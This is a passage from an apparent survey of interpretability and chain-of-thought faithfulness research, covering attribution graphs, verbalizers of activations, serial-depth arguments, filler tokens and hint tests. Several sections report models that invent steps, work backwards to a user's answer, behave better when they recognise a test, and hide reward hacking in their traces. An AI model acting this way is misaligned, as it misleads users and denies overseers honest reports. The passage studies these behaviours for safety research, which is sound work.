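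4. She measures the new probability of refusal. If it is 0.4, the patch has removed (0.9 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 83%, of the difference between the two prompts.

The prompt still reads "basic economy", so the change must come from the activation she copied. Repeating steps 3 and 4 at every layer and token shows where information about the fare influences the answer. For a 200-token prompt and a 30-layer model, that takes 6,000 runs.

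Patching is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so it is better evidence than finding information about the fare somewhere in the network. But the result depends on the pair of prompts, much as an attribution score depends on its baseline. Patching between two prompts that differ only in the fare doesn't show how the model handles "cancelled by: carrier". A small effect is hard to interpret because the model may reach the same refusal by another route that compensates for the patched one. An activation vector also encodes many things at once, so patching shows where the influence is but not what the vector represents.

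### Building an attribution graph

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, present a way around this. They train a second network to do part of the language model's work, using units that people can interpret more easily.

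Besides attention, each layer of a language model usually contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. Its training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + sparsity penalty

where y_ℓ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's imitation of it. The penalty keeps nearly all of the transcoder's units at zero for any given token. Researchers call these units features, though they are internal to the network, unlike the input features that SHAP and LIME score. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. Some features respond to a concept, such as Texas, while others raise the probability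 of certain outputs, such as the names of capital cities.

To explain an output, the researchers swap the MLPs for the transcoder and run the prompt. Two adjustments make this substitute match the original's output exactly on that prompt. "Error nodes" supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and the researchers copy the original's attention patterns (which tokens it draws information from, and how strongly) and hold them fixed. They also fix a rescaling step inside the model. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple product:

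A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of the target feature t. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards the "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. In the attribution graph, the features are nodes and the contributions are edges.

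Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, counting influence along every path. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original, and the researchers test it by intervening on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the pairing, or it might first identify the state. The graph shows both a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer route through "Texas".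 When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as the graph predicted. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more precise form of activation patching, because the researchers replaced one concept rather than everything in a vector.

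### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The graph of this computation contains two main routes and a third of intermediate precision. One main route estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other main route finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

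When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened but the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning would give 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also appeared in text unrelated to arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

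They also asked the model how it adds. They first asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and the model answered "95". When they then asked how it got there, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A graph for the "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including the estimate and the table entry.

This case tests an explanation given after the answer, not a reasoning trace. The model wrote no reasoning before "95", and its later explanation came too late to affect the answer. The explanation is plausible and partly right, since the model does look up what 6 + 9 ends in. But it leaves out the estimate and includes carrying, which does not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations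 in its training text, which mostly describe the method people use at school.

This example can't be evidence that reasoning traces are unfaithful, although people sometimes cite it as such. The model didn't write out the carrying before answering. If it had, the carried 1 would have become part of its input, and the model might have used it.

### Calculations written before the answer

Lindsey and colleagues compare reasoning traces with internal computation in three other cases, where the model wrote out a calculation on the way to an answer.

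One problem requires the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that the model got its result by computing the square root of 64, so it did perform the step it wrote down.

The other two require the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it had no access to. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that their method missed some computation.

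In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.755, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a step towards that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

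The researchers also varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the trace ended at whatever number the user suggested. In the square root problem, the model always concluded that the root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing. Anyone could run this test in a chat window and see that the suggestion affected the cosine answer. The graph also shows how it did so, which the trace concealed.

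These cases don't show how often traces are genuine, invented or worked backwards. Lindsey and colleagues chose somewhat artificial problems and already had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. When a graph works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that speed, an airline could trace one disputed refusal but not every refusal.

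The substitute model is also a rough copy. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. A smaller 18-layer test model, with its MLPs replaced and no error correction, predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out easy predictions, which would have raised the figure. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This is a fairly good match, but predictions are much less accurate for effects many layers after the change.

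Some of the tests are weaker than they look. Researchers usually suppress a whole group of features and choose the range of layers where this has the largest effect. Within that range, their technique guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

The graph's largest omission is why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku picks 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option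 as correct.

The graphs also contain only active features. In the refund case, the airline would most like to know why "cancelled by: carrier" made no difference, but the graph would omit a feature that should have responded to it and did not activate. The analyst could look for such a feature by comparing the graph with one for a booking that the agent did refund, if she could find a suitable booking.

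Tracing can also fail on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin.

### The dispute over the research programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that problems like these are inherent in explaining large models mechanistically. They consider such models complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, the model could probably have been far smaller. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will therefore leave out the rare cases, where many of the risks arise.

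They also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT responded to one kind of sentence in one dataset and to different sentences in another. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind then worked on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as transcoders do. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour, such as how honest it is.

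The argument from size is much stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one output. The graph for 36 + 59 covers one sum rather than compressing terabytes of weights, and it predicts reasonably well what happens when someone suppresses a part of it. The point about rare cases is stronger, since the scrambled malware request is one. Hendrycks and Hiscott also count the failures of saliency maps against mechanistic work, but these maps score inputs and don't describe internal parts.

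Two months before this critique, Lindsey and colleagues had defended working upwards from a model's parts. They argue that a top-down method can test a hypothesis about a model, but that someone has to think of the hypothesis first, which they expect to get harder as models become more capable. They report that many of their findings surprised them. The addition mechanism is a weaker example of a surprising finding, because other researchers had already found similar shortcuts by studying neurons.

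In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, said he no longer hoped for a complete account of a model. He thought that identifying most of the concepts it uses, most of the time, would still help if combined with other safety methods. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, which they describe as "far out of reach". They now choose tasks with measurable results that bear on the safety of advanced AI.

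Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was useful work on a model's internals, but much closer to representation engineering than to circuit tracing. One reader of their paper objected to the new policy, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work.

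Anthropic took longer to change course. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that an "MRI for AI" might be possible within five to ten years. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the need to find out why models had misbehaved in particular incidents. Another was concern that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down.

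Both laboratories have thus moved towards the critics' view of complete reverse-engineering, while continuing to study what happens inside models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues for more ambition. He worked on the early studies of the image classifier InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability startup Goodfire. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture that left its size and training data unchanged. If this holds for language models, as he believes it largely does, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of an imperfect substitute. They would still have to work out which neurons mattered for a given output and how they interacted. OpenAI's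 chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

### Models that put activations into words

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose instead of using graphs. A researcher gives the trained model an activation from the model under study and asks a question about it. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a wider range of tasks. These models matched or outperformed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

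Training on questions about activations requires correct answers, but researchers know what an activation encodes only in special cases, such as when they wrote the instructions the model was following. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies flaws in the standard training data and proposes using better conversations, as well as activations from several layers and tokens at once.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around the need for correct answers by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between the two activations:

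‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor receives only the text, so the text must contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation. The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions read like reasoning traces. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and didn't take it. The model never mentioned in its trace that the situation might be a test, but the verbalizer produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The verbalizer is a separate model, and it wrote this sentence to describe a vector from one layer at one token. Opus 4.6 never generated the sentence, though a reader could easily mistake it for an unstated part of the trace. It is a model-level explanation in the form of a process-level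 one, and it can be as plausible as any trace without being faithful.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that every claim in the text is true, because the training rewards the text as a whole and doesn't check individual claims. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, the verbalizer quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims remained common throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Readers can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model suspected or intended in the same way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a verbalizer may hallucinate the thinking it is meant to monitor.

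Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The information in the verbalizer's descriptions might still play no part in the model's output, so the researchers edited the descriptions to test this. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet. The verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The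 rhyme changed as intended about half the time. But the edit may simply have made "mouse" more likely, since that word was in the edited text.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewards even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of the reward so that even numbers incurred a penalty, but left the choice of number to the model. It gave odd numbers far more often than before the edit, and more often than when they added a random vector.

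The descriptions can also suggest hypotheses to test with other methods. In one case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active when the model read the question and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

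There is no comparable confirmation for the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether signs of suspicion vary as they should. They found these signs more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they made a test more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of the real conversations examined.

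Anthropic also had an automated auditor look for a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor found it in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had the verbalizer's descriptions of activations but no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Running the verbalizer on a whole transcript takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation.

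## What a reasoning trace does in producing the answer

A reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input before the answer, so it can help the model reach that answer. A verbalizer's description plays no part in producing the output it explains, and neither did Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

### The serial-depth argument

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues gave small models problems with long chains of dependent steps. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh. Numbers wrap around at 23, so 23 becomes 0 and 39 becomes 16.

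1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

According to the serial-depth argument, a model can't complete a long enough chain of dependent steps unless it writes down intermediate results. Each step needs the result of the one before it. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a layer that uses an intermediate result, such as 21, must come after the layer that computed it. The number of layers therefore limits how long the chain can be. But if the model writes "21", the next pass reads it at the bottom layer and can use all the layers to continue the chain.

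The results from small models fit the argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained a 12-layer model to give only the answer. It solved every problem with up to four operations, 85% of those with eight, 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with fifteen. Always answering 0 would score about 15%. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved 99% of the fifteen-operation problems.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the argument precise. They break a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and find the longest path between one piece of readable text and the next. The length of this path, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job, is the opaque serial depth. Operations that can run side by side add little to it. Summing 1,024 numbers, for example,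 takes only 10 rounds of adding pairs. For a standard model with L layers, activation vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D)

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the figure for the largest model. These figures are upper bounds set by the architecture. They don't mean that the largest model can reason through 11,662 steps without writing them out, since a single matrix multiplication accounts for many units of depth.

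The limit depends on the model's design. Some experimental models feed their last activation vector back in as input without turning it into a token, which multiplies their depth by the number of times they do this. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found no openly available reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, but calculated that even fairly small models of the experimental kind would far exceed that.

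The argument also does not cover short chains. The airline agent needed only to connect the fare to a rule and the rule to a refusal, and a large model could probably do that in one pass.

### Traces the model needs and traces it could do without

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues used this reasoning to distinguish two roles for a trace. In "CoT-as-computation", the model can't reach its answer in one pass, so it has to write out some of the work. In "CoT-as-rationalization", the model already has an answer and the trace justifies it, so the trace doesn't have to include the real reason.

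Researchers can measure how much a model needs its trace by subtracting its accuracy when it must answer immediately from its accuracy when it can write first. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, did this for eleven models on puzzles that encoded a hint. When the puzzle was a multiplication of large numbers, most models depended heavily on the trace. GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points without it, but Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. Most models could solve the logic puzzles immediately, but gpt-oss-120b could not. Whether a trace is necessary therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

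Other researchers study when the answer appears inside the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how well a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) and a reader of the trace can predict the final answer at the same point. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the probe was accurate from the beginning of the trace, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the probe's accuracy started lower and rose gradually.

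A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model might still have changed its answer later. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by cutting traces short. They found that models typically move from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer suddenly, often within a single step. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The steps before that point may have been essential, so one trace can contain both computation and text that makes no difference to the answer.

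An agent may also decide on an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written a single token of reasoning. When they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the decision flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often used its trace to justify the new decision instead of resisting it. If the airline agent works like this, it could have decided not to search the rules before it wrote "I have checked the rules", and that sentence would only have hidden the decision.

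Task difficulty also seems to matter in experiments that alter the trace. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For the open model Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school arithmetic, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error doesn't explain the difference, because changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 65% of cases on harder arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu conclude that traces on easy tasks are largely decorative. That slightly overstates the result, since a model that recovers from one wrong number may still rely on the rest of the trace.

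Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern inside a small model, Qwen 3-4B, as it judged whether requests to a music assistant were safe. Inserting flawed steps into the trace had a lasting effect on safety-related activations in "hard" cases and a brief one in "easy" cases. But Li and colleagues defined hard cases as those in which altering the trace damaged the model's performance, so some lasting internal effect was to be expected.

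### The trace as stored state

Even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, it may use the text differently from how a reader understands it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental work behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

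Levy and colleagues write the process as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k passes, M(S_k) is the token the model produces from it, and ⊕ means appending. Nothing else carries over from one pass to the next. (In practice the software stores some activations to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.) The text is therefore the state of the computation, the information needed to continue it, and different computations can leave the same state behind.

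Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach the sixth, the program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the 14 to get the 42, but the list doesn't show how it combined the numbers. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would leave 1, 5, 42, and a reader would not know that anything was missing. A third program might add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 when it read them back. It would still report 42, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is useless to a reader who doesn't know about the added 10.

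In the terms used for judging explanations, each of these lists is causally relevant, but none is complete, and the last is also misleading. Because the programs are hypothetical, they show only that a useful trace could mean something different to the model, not that the traces of real models do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that language models should use words in roughly the same senses as people, because the models first learn to predict text written by people. They add that this argument gets weaker if developers greatly expand the later training that rewards useful reasoning.

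Some evidence supports both views. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports an experiment that removed everything except numbers and symbols from the traces. Performance hardly changed, so the words were dispensable, as Levy and colleagues would predict. But the numbers that remained were ordinary intermediate results that a reader could follow.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to reading human thought into traces at all. Their best-known target is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its paper on R1 and related reasoning models. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden realisation, but the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in that its input is one token longer. They are right that the word is not evidence of a realisation, but it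 could still affect the answer, for instance by making the model more likely to revise an earlier step.

### Computing over dots

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are the extreme case of text that is useful but has no meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three items in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in each digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With twelve items, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right 100% of the time.

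The dots help because the model computes a set of activations at each one. It can work on all the pairs in parallel, adding one pair of items at each dot and then using the next layer to check whether a third item completes any of the sums. Dots don't help in the same way with a chain like the manatee problem, because a dot can't carry the 21 from a high layer back to the bottom one for the next step.

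The model also had to learn to use filler dots from worked examples that listed the sums of pairs. Training on dots alone didn't help, and neither did training on examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common tests when given filler.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that two large open models now benefit from filler dots without special training. One task was to solve linked equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then compute 3da − 79. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. A reader can learn nothing from the dots, but the researchers could recover intermediate values from the activations in 82 to 94% of cases across four kinds of task. When they copied the activations at the dots from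 one equation problem to another, the second answer changed 35% of the time, but it became the first problem's answer only 6% of the time.

These equations form a chain, but this doesn't contradict the serial-depth argument, because the intermediate values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately. The dots gave the model more room to carry out its usual single-pass computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is good evidence that written steps can track the computation, at least on simple problems with a fixed format for the steps.

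### Training on corrupted traces

If a trace helps because of its content, a model trained on nonsensical traces should do badly. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a correct path and a log of a standard search algorithm looking for it. The log records every square the algorithm considers, so a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid search. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze.

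Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their arithmetic problems. They also trained models on traces in which the tokens in at least the first 10% of sentences were shuffled.

| Traces in training | Mazes solved | Arithmetic, 1–15 operations | Arithmetic, 15 operations | Arithmetic, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | not tested | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
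| Swapped between problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The maze figures are for models trained and tested on one type of maze. The arithmetic models' training problems had at most 15 operations.

Models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces, yet they did as well on the mazes as models trained on correct traces, and much better on some unfamiliar mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. The model may instead use an irrelevant trace as it would use filler dots, but the experiment doesn't test this.

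The arithmetic results are less favourable to meaningless traces. The model with swapped traces solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for the model with no trace. The swapped-trace model succeeded mostly on short problems that fit into a single pass, and on longer ones it did little better than always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the content of the trace should matter for harder arithmetic problems because they need more steps in sequence, whereas unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a fixed grid.

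Accuracy barely fell with the lightly shuffled traces, even though the checker rejected all of them. However, the shuffled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest was intact. Accuracy on problems with 15 operations fell to 75% when 30% of the sentences were shuffled, and to 43% when half were. A model can evidently use a partly unreadable trace, but it still needs the information in it.

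### Correct answers with invalid traces

The model trained on correct arithmetic traces also produced invalid ones. Each problem comes with a complete record of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step. The program checks that the trace defines each name before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, contains no arithmetic errors, and ends with the quantity the question asks for. Among correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems with 23, the hardest level tested. In more than half of those invalid traces, a reader could find the errors only by going back to the problem.

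The results on mazes were similar. When a model trained on valid searches produced a correct path, its trace was valid 93% of the time on easy mazes and 52% of the time on the hardest.

The 31.6% figure covers 750 traces, of which 352 were too garbled for the checker to parse. Another 377 used the wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 of these, the mistake left the value unchanged, as it would if step 4 of the manatee problem used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, since both are 21. In 119 others, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Most of these mistakes therefore happened not to affect the answer, and the 31.6% leaves out the many others that led to wrong answers. Over all the problems with 23 operations, 94% of valid traces came with a correct answer, compared with about a third of invalid ones. Validity is therefore still informative about whether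 the answer is correct, although a correct answer is weak evidence that the trace is valid.

Puduppully and colleagues warn that a model may do useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid. They did not measure faithfulness, and they caution against extending the results from small models trained on artificial problems to the most capable models.

They also show that a reader can easily mistake a pattern learned from training traces for planning. Earlier researchers took it as a sign of planning that models trained on these problems compute only the quantities they need, but the training traces never contained unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, the model did so too. When they asked the original model for a quantity from the middle of the chain, it sometimes continued past that quantity towards the end of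 the chain.

### Summaries shown in place of traces

Users of commercial models often don't see the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes offers a tidied summary, while DeepSeek's R1 shows the full trace, which often runs to pages even for a simple problem. They treat summaries like o1's as after-the-fact explanations and exclude them from their argument about traces.

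A summary can leave out a step or make a muddled one look orderly, even if the trace was faithful. If the airline's analyst had received only "The agent reviewed the fare conditions and declined the request," she could not have told whether the agent had written that it checked the rules or whether the review appeared only in the summary. She also could not have learned anything about the refusal by deleting part of that sentence and rerunning the agent, because the agent had not read the summary when it refused.

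## Whether reasoning traces disclose what influenced the answer

Even a complete trace may not contain the reason for the answer. Suppose someone at the airline adds the line "refunds are too high this month" to the agent's instructions, and this makes the agent more likely to refuse. The trace could cite the fare conditions and contribute to the refusal without ever mentioning the added line. To find out how often this happens, researchers add an influence themselves, so they know what the trace should mention.

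### The hint test

Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions and follow the same steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, say C.
2. They pick another option, say B, and ask again with a cue that points to it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". B is usually a wrong answer.
3. If the model now answers B, they count it as having followed the hint. They set aside questions on which it kept its answer, switched to a third option, or had chosen B from the start.
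4. They check whether the trace from the second run credits the hint, either by searching for telltale words or by having another language model read it.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the score as

score = Σ 1[a ≠ h, a′ = h, trace credits h] / Σ 1[a ≠ h, a′ = h]

where a is the answer without the hint, a′ is the answer with it, h is the hinted option, and 1[…] equals 1 when everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If hints move 40 answers to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 traces credit the hint, the score is 25%. Papers usually call this number faithfulness. It measures something narrower, which is completeness with respect to one factor that the researchers already know about.

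Some switches to B are not caused by the hint. Any change in wording can change a model's answer when it has no strong preference among the options, and about a third of random switches would land on B because there are three other options to switch to. In these cases, a trace that doesn't mention the hint hasn't omitted an influence on the answer. This matters most for weak hints, which cause few switches.

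Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and their traces never mentioned the pattern. When it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote arguments for the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). (They also give 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity. The 2026 revision of their paper keeps only the fall in accuracy.)

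Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, a model was trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend). It mentioned this in less than 2% of cases. Because of that training, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

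### Why the scores vary so much

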